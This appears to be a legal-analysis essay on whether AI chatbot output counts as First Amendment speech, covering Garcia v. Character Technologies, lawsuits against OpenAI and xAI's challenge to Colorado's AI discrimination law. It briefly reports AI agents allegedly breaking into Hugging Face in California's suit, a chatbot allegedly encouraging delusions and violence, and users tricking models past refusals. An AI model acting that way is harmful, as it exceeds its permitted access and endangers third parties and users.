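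The company still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and it did not persuade Conway. It had compared the Characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, because courts protect expression in both settings. Conway replied that the question was how the output resembled those things. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and characters, and in her view the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do the same. Garcia had argued that speech requires an intention to express something. Conway agreed with the company that this test was meant for conduct such as flag-burning, but she concluded that even pure speech has to be expressive. Citing Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, she thought the output looked more like the result of a company leaving a decision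 to an AI tool than like a choice made by people. She was therefore "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

Some reports overstated this as a ruling that chatbots have no protection. Courthouse News wrote that Conway had said the company's language models "are not speech", and then quoted the more cautious sentence. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project list the rejection of the speech defence among the order's important holdings. The report carried by the Free Speech Center is more accurate because it keeps the words "at this stage". The company had asked Conway to end the case before anyone had gathered evidence, and she found that it had not made the necessary argument. She could have changed her mind after learning how the company trained its model, and no other court has to follow a trial judge's order.

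Conway's ruling on product liability had a more immediate effect. Strict liability in Florida applies only to products. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they are divided over apps. Conway relied on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design for distracting the driver. She allowed Garcia's product claims only so far as they arose from defects in Character.AI rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms, such as "Uhm", that the company had given its Characters. This approach could let a plaintiff reach trial even if the outputs were fully protected.

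Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticizes almost every part of the order. Goldman, a law professor, calls the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas "completely nonsensical", because the design is part of the developer's expression and nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. This objection is strong against the claim about mannerisms, since "Uhm" is a word in the output, but weak against the claim about age checks, which happen before the chatbot produces anything. Goldman also argues that a state cannot constitutionally require age checks online, but that argument is now in doubt because, a month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate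 Over Online Speech*, would settle whether a chatbot is a product by applying product-liability law to AI systems, but it would not settle what the First Amendment allows.

Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and he argues that Conway should have asked who was speaking. He also notes that Barrett's concurrence is not the law. He blames the defendants for some of the confusion. By relying on their users' right to receive the output, they avoided saying whether they had published it themselves. That silence would help them if someone later sued them for defamation.

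Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE supported the request, warning that early decisions about a new technology can become the default for decades, as happened with the first appeals-court ruling on Section 230. No appeals court had ruled on the question when the parties settled in January 2026, and none appears to have done so since. In April 2026, the introduction to Evelyn Mary Aswad's article *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026), on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, still described scholars as divided over whether and how the First Amendment protects the output of generative AI.

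### Output as the developer's speech

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Lemley, Henderson and Volokh are "inclined to say" that the First Amendment protects AI output. They base this view on the rights of the people who create AI programs and, more confidently, on the rights of the people who use them.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor and one of the three, explains the argument about creators more fully in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024). Like Barthold, he treats a developer's decisions about training and safeguards as editorial. He compares the developer to a newspaper publisher, who guides what the paper prints by hiring reporters and setting procedures, and sees no reason for the law to treat the developer differently because it works through software. He adds that developers' choices partly reflect their ideologies, and that some boast of their "uncensored" models.

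Salib replies that a developer is not trying to communicate anything in particular. He contrasts a chatbot with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state. Its creators used the game to say something about the banality of evil. A general chatbot is designed to produce almost any text, so most of its outputs are on subjects its developers know nothing about, and many express opinions they would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who influence how their children talk but do not speak through them.

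Salib also thinks that being a corporation does not help the developer's case. The Supreme Court has justified corporate speech rights as protecting the people behind the company. If some pastors write an appeal and form a company to publish it, the state should not be able to suppress their words by suing the company. But on this reasoning, a corporation cannot have a free-speech claim that none of its people could have made, and Salib thinks no OpenAI employee is speaking when ChatGPT suggests a recipe.

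He is probably right about the recipe. In 2024 he thought it nearly impossible to make a generative AI system reliably express a person's own thoughts, but his argument is much less convincing where a developer can show that its model follows written guidelines on a subject. Courts could end up protecting only some of a model's outputs as its developer's speech, which would be untidy but no stranger than treating different parts of a newspaper differently.

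A developer that claims the output as its own also has to accept responsibility for it. Volokh thinks Section 230 would not protect AI companies, because their programs compose the text themselves. He also thinks a warning that the chatbot may make mistakes would not prevent a libel suit, just as a newspaper that accuses a man of child abuse cannot escape liability by adding that the report may be inaccurate. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That would be hard to prove the first time a model invents an accusation, but much easier if the company does nothing after the victim reports it.

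### Output as the user's speech

People use chatbots to write letters, speeches and articles that they publish as their own. Volokh compares chatbots to cameras. Several appeals courts have recognised a right to record the police in public because the recording can become part of what the person filming says later, even though that person may say nothing at the time. Sunstein's point about human speakers also applies here, since a ban on creating material with AI regulates the person who wants to create it.

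Salib accepts that some chatbot output is the user's own speech. A writer who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay is using a tool, and so is a performance artist who spends a month repeating whatever a model tells her through an earpiece. But he doubts that this is true of most answers, because people usually ask questions to get something they have not thought of, and a friend's advice does not become the speech of the person who asked for it.

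The main disagreement is about how much protection a tool deserves. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh would protect chatbots as fully as the internet and social media. Salib would treat them like loudspeakers or theatre buildings, which the government can regulate under intermediate scrutiny. Neither view fits every use. In *Garcia*, the messages Sewell wrote, under names he invented for himself, were plainly speech, but it would be harder to say that he was also the author of the chatbot's replies.

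### Output as information people have a right to receive

Volokh thinks the readers' interest is probably the strongest ground for protecting AI output, and it does not require deciding who the speaker is. Courts value free speech because it helps people govern themselves and look for the truth, and a reader can do both with a text whose author has no rights. Dead people have no constitutional rights, but a state could not ban Machiavelli's books for that reason. Volokh imagines a state law banning AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion or climate change. Whatever its effect on the developer, the law would keep readers from arguments they might have found persuasive.

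Barthold's defence of AI also depends mainly on readers' interests. A speaker on the Hoover Institution's podcast *AI And Free Speech* says the Supreme Court's cases on the right to receive ideas are partly about freedom of thought. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a tool for finding information and creating knowledge as well as for communicating. FIRE fears that if output is not speech, governments will gain power over what people can learn.

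Salib agrees that readers have rights but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors had invited Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a law that excluded people who advocated communism. A law that singled out an American's opinions would almost certainly have been unconstitutional, but Mandel was a foreigner abroad with no First Amendment rights. The professors therefore had only their own right to hear him, and the Supreme Court held that the government could override it with a legitimate and bona fide reason. Salib would apply the same standard to most rules about AI output.

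Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* is a special case because it concerned immigration, where Congress has unusually wide powers. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the government tried to deport a foreign union organiser who had published communist literature. The organiser had speech rights because he lived in the United States, and he won. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration. The Supreme Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, because the state had a substantial reason and the prisoners had no right to that kind of interview.

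These cases suggest that it matters whether the speaker has rights, but they are weak support for a general rule. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The foreign publishers had no more rights than the Belgian professor, but the American addressee won. Salib explains this as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which was part of the problem. But reading a chatbot's answer is more like receiving a pamphlet in the post than like bringing a professor into the country or interviewing a prisoner.

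Goldman is instead uncomfortable celebrating a user's right to receive messages when the user was allegedly addicted to them and came to harm. But that right would not necessarily defeat every claim like Garcia's, since a right to read political arguments does not imply a right to an app without age checks.

### Output as no one's speech

Salib reaches his conclusion by elimination. The output is not the speech of the developer or the user, and a chatbot cannot have speech rights of its own because it is neither human nor a group of humans. Conway made the same point in a footnote, citing an appeals court's ruling that a talking cat was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Salib still thinks chatbot outputs are so much like speech that the law should treat them in some ways as the speech of a foreigner abroad.

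Salib wants this result because he thinks full protection would endanger AI safety laws. The only way to tell instructions for making a nerve agent from instructions for making bubble bath is to read them, so a ban on the first is content-based and would face strict scrutiny. A very narrow ban might survive. But users can often trick a model that refuses one request into answering a similar one, so he thinks an effective law would also have to penalize help in making less dangerous substances, such as tear gas or rat poison, as a margin of safety. A court applying strict scrutiny might well find that too broad. Under the rule for speech that encourages crime, the state would have to show that the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action, which it could not do when a model misbehaves against its developer's wishes.

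The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, has argued in litigation over social media that the First Amendment should not protect everything a technology company's algorithms do, because companies could then challenge ordinary consumer protection rules about design and personal data as censorship. If the protection were that broad, an AI developer might also claim a constitutional right to the personal information its model needs to produce its "speech".

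Defenders of protection reply that the First Amendment already allows many such rules. Volokh would apply the existing exceptions for defamation and other unprotected speech to AI, and FIRE would do the same for fraud and crime. These exceptions address part of the concern about consumer protection, but they do not fully answer Salib's argument, because they usually depend on what a speaker knew or intended, and a safety law has to work before anyone has formed an intent. Many safeguards, however, do not involve punishing an output. For example, a state can require secure storage of a model's weights without deciding whose speech the model's answers are.

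### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 a lawsuit in federal court alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan the attack. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the plaintiffs say that Ikner asked ChatGPT about the busiest times at the student union, and that OpenAI should have built it to alert someone when police might need to investigate a plan for imminent harm. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill.

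OpenAI has made a similar argument. In one case, it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It then asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

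OpenAI's point about factual information is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT should not have said when the student union was busy. He could have learned the same thing from shops, timetables or other students. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police, because that claim concerns what OpenAI did with the user's messages and would not require ChatGPT to change its replies. A duty to report users would raise serious privacy problems, but these do not mainly concern the developer's freedom of speech.

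The argument that OpenAI had no duty may matter more than the constitutional one. Negligence law has often protected speech by holding that authors owe no duty of care to everyone who might act on their words. Jane Bambauer, who teaches both free-speech and tort law, considers the two issues together in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, her response to the *Garcia* order. Conway had found a duty because Character Technologies created a foreseeable risk by releasing its app and could control that risk. A court could reject that reasoning in the shooting cases and dismiss them without deciding whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

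The state of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* calls it the first suit by a state against the company over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing a dangerous chatbot as safe for children, failing to warn users, and aiding mass shooters. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model and legislators to use it as a list of problems to address, whether or not Florida wins.

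A speech defence would be strongest against the accusation of aiding shooters, which depends on the content of ChatGPT's answers. It would be weak against the accusation about marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked for a temporary injunction. Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of admitting that it cannot regulate its own technology. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before anyone has proved it unlawful. If ChatGPT's output is speech, OpenAI could object to any part of the injunction that restricts what ChatGPT may tell adults. An order to pause training new models would be closer to regulating conduct.

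Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI's public response relied on its protections for young users and its wish to work with the states, not on free speech. The case mixes the same two kinds of claim as Florida's, and a court might have to separate OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT from the statements ChatGPT generated.

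A speech defence would be difficult, however, in California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI, under any of the theories above. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026) reports that the state blames inadequate safeguards for an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' commands were text, but the harm came from what the commands did to another company's computers, and it would have been the same if no one had read them. By early December, OpenAI had had less than three weeks to respond to the suit.

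### If output is not speech, can a state dictate its politics?

If a court adopted Salib's view and a state then enacted the neutrality clause of the imaginary AI Responsibility Act, which requires politically neutral answers about immigration, the developer could no longer rely on *Barnette* or *Hurley*. Those cases protect speakers from having to express someone else's message, and on Salib's view the chatbot's output is nobody's speech. The developer would need another argument for why the state cannot choose the opinions in that output.

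The best precedent is *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). Several teenagers had burned a cross in the yard of a Black family, and the city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had interpreted the ordinance to cover only "fighting words", insults so provocative that the First Amendment does not protect them. Although the city could have banned all fighting words, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it banned only those that expressed views the city disliked. Justice Scalia's majority opinion explained that, similarly, a government may punish libel but may not single out libel that criticises the government.

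The majority allowed a legislature to ban only part of an unprotected category of speech if it chooses that part for the same reason the whole category is unprotected. For instance, a law may single out threats against the president because the dangers that justify banning threats are especially great when the president is the target. Under this rule, a state could ban AI systems from giving instructions for the deadliest weapons without also banning less dangerous material, but it could not ban those instructions only in answers that sympathise with a particular political movement. The rule would not support the neutrality clause either, because an unbalanced answer about immigration does not belong to any unprotected category.

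*R.A.V.* is difficult to use in this way because the teenager was a person expressing a repellent opinion, and the majority worried about the government taking sides against people like him. Salib reads the case as a rule about protected speakers and asks whether it applies when there is no such speaker. Four justices agreed with the result in *R.A.V.* but rejected the majority's reasoning, so a court that disliked the rule would also have some authority for keeping it narrow.

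Even then, readers would keep their rights, but it is unclear how much those rights would protect. *Kleindienst* is the most worrying precedent, because the law there excluded people for the political doctrines they advocated. Salib admits that, read broadly, the case might allow viewpoint-based rules about AI output. But he suspects that its immigration and national security setting did matter on this point, and he distinguishes limiting a subject from distorting what people can read about it to serve political orthodoxy. *Pell* supports his caution. In rejecting the prisoners' own claims, the Supreme Court stressed that they had other ways to communicate and that the rule did not discriminate by content. A leading opinion in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) likewise gave school boards some freedom to remove library books, but not in a "narrowly partisan or political manner". Only some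 of the justices in the majority joined that opinion. It concerned the government's own libraries, where the state should have more freedom than it has over a private chatbot.

In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule for adult cinemas because the city's aim was to prevent crime, even though officials had to know what films a cinema showed to apply the rule. Salib argues that a ban on outputs that help people make weapons is similar, since its purpose is to prevent deaths and not to suppress an idea. *Renton* would not help a state defend a political mandate such as the neutrality clause, because nobody can explain the harm the clause addresses without referring to the opinions in the answers. The case might not save every safety law either, since the Supreme Court has seldom relied on it outside the regulation of adult businesses.

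So courts could accept that no one is speaking and still keep the bar on viewpoint mandates. If they also accepted Austin and Levy's view that users have no right to receive a model's output, little or nothing of that bar would remain. The neutrality clause would then need only a rational purpose, which a legislature could easily claim.

A state that conceded readers' right to receive information could still argue that the right protects them only from losing information, and that making a chatbot add the other side's case takes nothing away. That argument might work for a short notice attached to every answer, but it would not work for a general duty of neutrality, because people often want a one-sided text. A student preparing for a debate may ask for the best case for open borders, and a chatbot that had to be neutral could not give it to her.

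## Colorado's discrimination law and xAI's claim of compelled viewpoint

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over SB 24-205, a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when businesses use them to hire, lend or rent. xAI claimed that the law would force Grok to express the state's opinions about fairness, doing for race roughly what the imaginary neutrality clause would do for immigration. Colorado repealed the law a month after the suit, before it took effect, and by mid-November no court had ruled on the claim. The dispute is still instructive because a rule about hiring decisions may work partly by changing a model that also answers political questions.

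### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price or terms of any of these.

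The law defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which using an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. Differential treatment means treating people differently because of the characteristic. Differential impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, means that a neutral-looking rule excludes one group much more often than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but complained that it regulated results "regardless of intent".

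The definition exempted any system that a company offered or used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A university, for example, could have used AI to find and invite promising students from groups that rarely apply.

Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". They also had to give their business customers documents about those risks and what they had done to reduce them, and publish a summary. They had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated. The customers, whom the law called deployers, also owed consumers reasonable care. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s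 Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, deployers also needed a risk-management programme and a yearly assessment of each system's impact. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### How xAI gets from hiring to viewpoint

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, begins its free-speech argument with the judgements that developers make when they train and instruct a model. The complaint illustrates these with basketball. A model trained on ordinary text might name Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets as the best player, but a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets could train it on selected data until it named Shai Gilgeous-Alexander instead. xAI also quotes Grok's published system prompts, one of which tells the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.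 From this it concludes that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive, like a platform's choices in *Moody*.

The system prompts are good evidence for xAI. The company can claim both that Grok has no ideology and that Grok's design expresses a viewpoint, just as a newspaper that promises to print the truth regardless of whom it offends still has an editorial policy. The word "every" is harder to defend, because some of a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to mark down applicants with foreign degrees, may not reflect anyone's choice. xAI calls the details of Grok's design "irrelevant to this lawsuit", but after *Moody* and Judge Davila's ruling on recommendation feeds, a court would probably want to know them.

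xAI has a second route if a judge doubts, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*, that a developer is speaking through its chatbot. It relies on its users' right to receive Grok's answers, citing *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda in the post.

xAI then argues that the duty of care would force it to change those answers. Its lawyers describe techniques that researchers have proposed for reducing bias, such as adding "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer", rewriting system prompts, or suppressing the parts of a model that contribute most to biased outputs. They also point out that the law required developers to document their "mitigation" measures, which suggests that the legislature expected developers to take some. Users would then get what xAI calls "sanitized versions" of Grok's outputs.

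This step depends on reading the duty broadly. The law's definition covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, and the developer's duty covered only risks from intended and contracted uses. In its complaint, xAI tends not to mention either limit when it describes the law as an attempt to write the state's views into AI systems. xAI has a stronger objection to the definition of a "substantial factor", which included any use of AI to generate "any content" about a consumer that someone then used as a basis for a decision. Its example is a judge who has an AI system list clerkship applicants in a spreadsheet, with their law schools and grades. That could make the system high-risk, although the list would hardly introduce any bias.

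Finally, xAI argues that the law was content-based because it applied to outputs about jobs and loans but not to outputs about protein folding, and viewpoint-based because of the diversity exemption. In xAI's view, Colorado opposed only "the wrong kind of disparate impact" rather than all unequal results. The law would therefore face strict scrutiny, and xAI thinks it would fail because existing civil-rights statutes already forbid intentional discrimination without affecting anyone's speech.

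The exemption reflected a value judgement, but that alone does not make it a preference for one opinion over another. It depended on why a company used a system, and a company could have qualified for it while publicly opposing affirmative action. Even if xAI won on this point, it would not necessarily be free from the duty of care. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), which xAI cites for another purpose, the Supreme Court found that an exemption for government debt collectors made a ban on automated calls content-based. It then struck out the exemption and left the ban in place, so the consultants who had sued still could not make their calls. A court could have treated Colorado's diversity exemption the same way.

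xAI also claims that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado, denied equal protection and compelled speech through its disclosure duties, an objection that it has raised separately against California's training-data law.

### The Justice Department's equal-protection claim

The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a government's power to treat people differently by race or sex. The department did not bring a free-speech claim. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join this kind of equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance.

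*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) separates the government's claim into two theories. The first is that the law compelled discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results would adjust its system by race or sex until the results were equal. The second is that the law authorised discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity.

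Neither theory requires a court to decide whether an AI output is speech. The equal-protection claim is therefore in one way more ambitious than xAI's free-speech claim, since it would also apply to a credit-scoring formula that produces no text. It could also threaten laws that have nothing to do with AI. Federal law has long recognised disparate-impact claims, and if the risk of such a claim amounts to compelled discrimination, many older statutes have the same defect. Justice Scalia warned in 2009 that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact laws are consistent with equal protection. In 2015 the Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act by five votes to four, but it cautioned against interpreting the Act in a way that would push developers and landlords towards racial quotas.

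The authorisation theory seems weaker. An exemption from one state law does not excuse anyone from federal law, so an employer that rejected white applicants to increase diversity could still be sued under the Civil Rights Act. xAI goes further than the government and argues that a developer could have escaped the law entirely by redesigning its model to promote diversity. But the exemption applied only if expanding a pool was the system's *sole* purpose, so Grok, which people also use to write emails and analyse business data, could hardly have qualified.

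### Colorado's best answers

Colorado has not yet defended the law on its merits, because the court suspended the deadline for the state's reply. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic" and needed fixing. The strongest answers to xAI come from the text of the law and from older civil-rights cases.

The state could start with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Civil Rights Act forbade them, whether or not the company meant to discriminate. The tests consisted of words and numbers, and someone chose the questions,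 but the Court treated them as part of how the company selected workers. A model's score for a job applicant serves much the same purpose. *Griggs* also shows that liability for unintended results existed long before Colorado's law, which answers Polis's complaint about intent, at least as a matter of history.

The more useful case on speech is *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). A newspaper printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and a city commission ordered it to stop. The newspaper argued, much as xAI does, that arranging its pages was an editorial judgement. The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four. Choosing workers by sex was illegal for most of these jobs, so the advertisements, including their placement, were part of an illegal transaction. The majority added that the newspaper could still publish its opinion of the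 ordinance and of sex preferences in hiring.

Colorado could make the same argument against xAI. Its law regulated the treatment of applicants, borrowers and tenants, and applied to a model's output only when someone used it to make decisions about them. The word "unlawful" in the definition supports this argument, because it suggests that the state was asking developers to guard against discrimination that other laws already prohibited, not to accept a new theory of fairness.

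*Hurley* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) limit this defence. In *303 Creative*, which xAI cites repeatedly, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a website designer create wedding sites that expressed a message she rejected. So calling a law an anti-discrimination law does not settle whether it is constitutional, and a court has to examine what the law does in the case before it. A website celebrating a marriage plainly expresses something, but it is less clear what Grok expresses when it rates a mortgage application.

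### A hiring score and an answer about affirmative action

Suppose a Colorado company buys access to Grok to rate 1,000 job applicants from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who scores above 70. Women score above 70 much less often than men, partly because the model takes points off for gaps in employment. SB 24-205 would clearly have covered this use, because the score is a recommendation about particular people and the company bases its decision on it.

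xAI's speech claim is weak here. A woman who scores 64 loses the interview even if nobody at the company thinks about what the number means or whether they agree with it. The harm would be the same if the software moved her file to a different folder without displaying a score at all. A court would probably see this as regulation of a hiring decision, with at most an incidental effect on speech, and under *O'Brien* the state would have a good chance of winning.

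xAI might object that the score is accurate, because people with gaps in employment really do perform worse in the job, and that the state is demanding a false one. But under federal employment law an employer can defend a requirement with a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If Colorado's word "unlawful" carried that defence with it, as seems natural, a score that really predicted performance could have survived. The state would mainly have threatened scores that penalised women for something with little bearing on their work.

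The Justice Department's claim is stronger in this example, though how much stronger depends on the remedy. A developer that stops penalising gaps in employment applies the same rule to everyone, whereas one that adds ten points to every woman's score treats applicants differently by sex. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 already forbids employers to adjust employment test scores in that way, so a developer could not safely have complied with Colorado's law by doing so. The department worries that companies afraid of liability will make such adjustments quietly, and they would be hard to detect inside a large model. xAI has some evidence that overcorrection happens. It cites research by Anthropic engineers who found that an early version of Claude favoured women and people who were not white in some simulated decisions.

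Suppose a student asks Grok whether universities should practise affirmative action, and Grok argues that they should not. This answer is political speech, closer to a newspaper editorial than to the job advertisements in *Pittsburgh Press*. If a law made Grok present the case for affirmative action, *Moody* and *Barnette* would be strong authority against it, assuming that Grok's answers are protected. But SB 24-205 did not apply to this answer, because it covered content "concerning a consumer" that someone used as a basis for a decision about that consumer, and the student's question was not about anyone in particular.

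xAI's best reply is that both outputs come from the same model. If it retrains Grok to rate women and men more equally, it may also change what Grok tells the student about discrimination. This is a serious argument, because training often has effects beyond the examples a developer uses. It would be decisive if retraining the whole model were the only way to comply.

The complaint suggests that it is not. The same Anthropic engineers also tested changing the model's instructions to reduce bias. A developer could add such instructions only when a customer uses the model to assess people, and leave the public chatbot unchanged. A contract can also separate the two uses. xAI's consumer terms already forbid people to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit or housing, although its business terms do not expressly do so. A company that chooses to sell its model for hiring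 has a weaker claim that the rules for hiring tools interfere with its political opinions.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a recruiter asks Grok to summarise a candidate's career, and the summary adds that she may soon leave because she has just married. The summary is prose that contains an opinion, and the recruiter may act on it. If a manager had written it in a personnel file, it would be evidence of sex discrimination, and it is hard to see why a developer should have more freedom to supply it than a manager. But the law's phrase "any content" could also have covered interview questions or a neutral summary of a writing sample, which are much less closely connected to discrimination. To uphold the law, a court would have needed to read that phrase narrowly.

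### The stay and the replacement law

On 27 April, three days after the Justice Department intervened, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an arrangement that xAI, the department and Colorado had all requested, without ruling on xAI's arguments. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation of SB 24-205, or of a law replacing it in the same legislative session, if the violation occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days afterwards. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules to implement the law. Cooper and colleagues describe the arrangement as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit the protection to one company.

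Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. State senator Robert Rodriguez called the original law, which he had sponsored, "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops the annual impact assessments but keeps duties to disclose information and preserve records, and the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory acts.

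PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. That fairly describes which systems the law covers, but it is a little misleading about what companies must do. The old law made them responsible for unequal outcomes, while the new one mostly requires them to explain and document how they use the technology. The title of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes this better.

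The replacement removes the provision that xAI's viewpoint claim mainly relied on. Without a duty to prevent disparate impact, xAI can no longer easily argue that Colorado is forcing it to change Grok's answers, and the Justice Department loses most of its argument about compelled discrimination. xAI may amend its complaint, but it would probably have to focus on the disclosure duties, which raise the different question of whether a state can compel a company to disclose facts.

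Weiser must adopt rules on those duties by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. He scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). As of 16 November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. If Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to request one. The new law could therefore take effect on time and still be unenforceable for months.

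### The December 2025 executive order

The federal campaign against Colorado's law began before xAI sued. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which criticised state laws for requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". The order named only Colorado's law, and warned that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to "produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

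Trump instructed several agencies to act on this view. The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of burdensome state laws, including any that require models to alter their "truthful outputs". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, was to explain when that ban overrides such laws. The theory is that a company would deceive its customers if it obeyed a state law requiring it to make its model less truthful.

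An executive order cannot invalidate a state law by itself. The government needs either a valid federal statute or regulation that conflicts with the law, or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The FTC theory also has a problem, because a company that tells its customers how it has adjusted a model is not obviously deceiving them.

It is also unclear what counts as a truthful output in the cases Colorado's law covered. A model that misstates how many years an applicant has worked is wrong, but a score of 64 out of 100 is true or false only relative to a measure of a good employee that the developer or employer chose. The order's language fits factual answers much better than ratings of people. If a state did require a chatbot to give false answers about, say, crime statistics, the First Amendment would be a more direct objection than deceptive-trade law.

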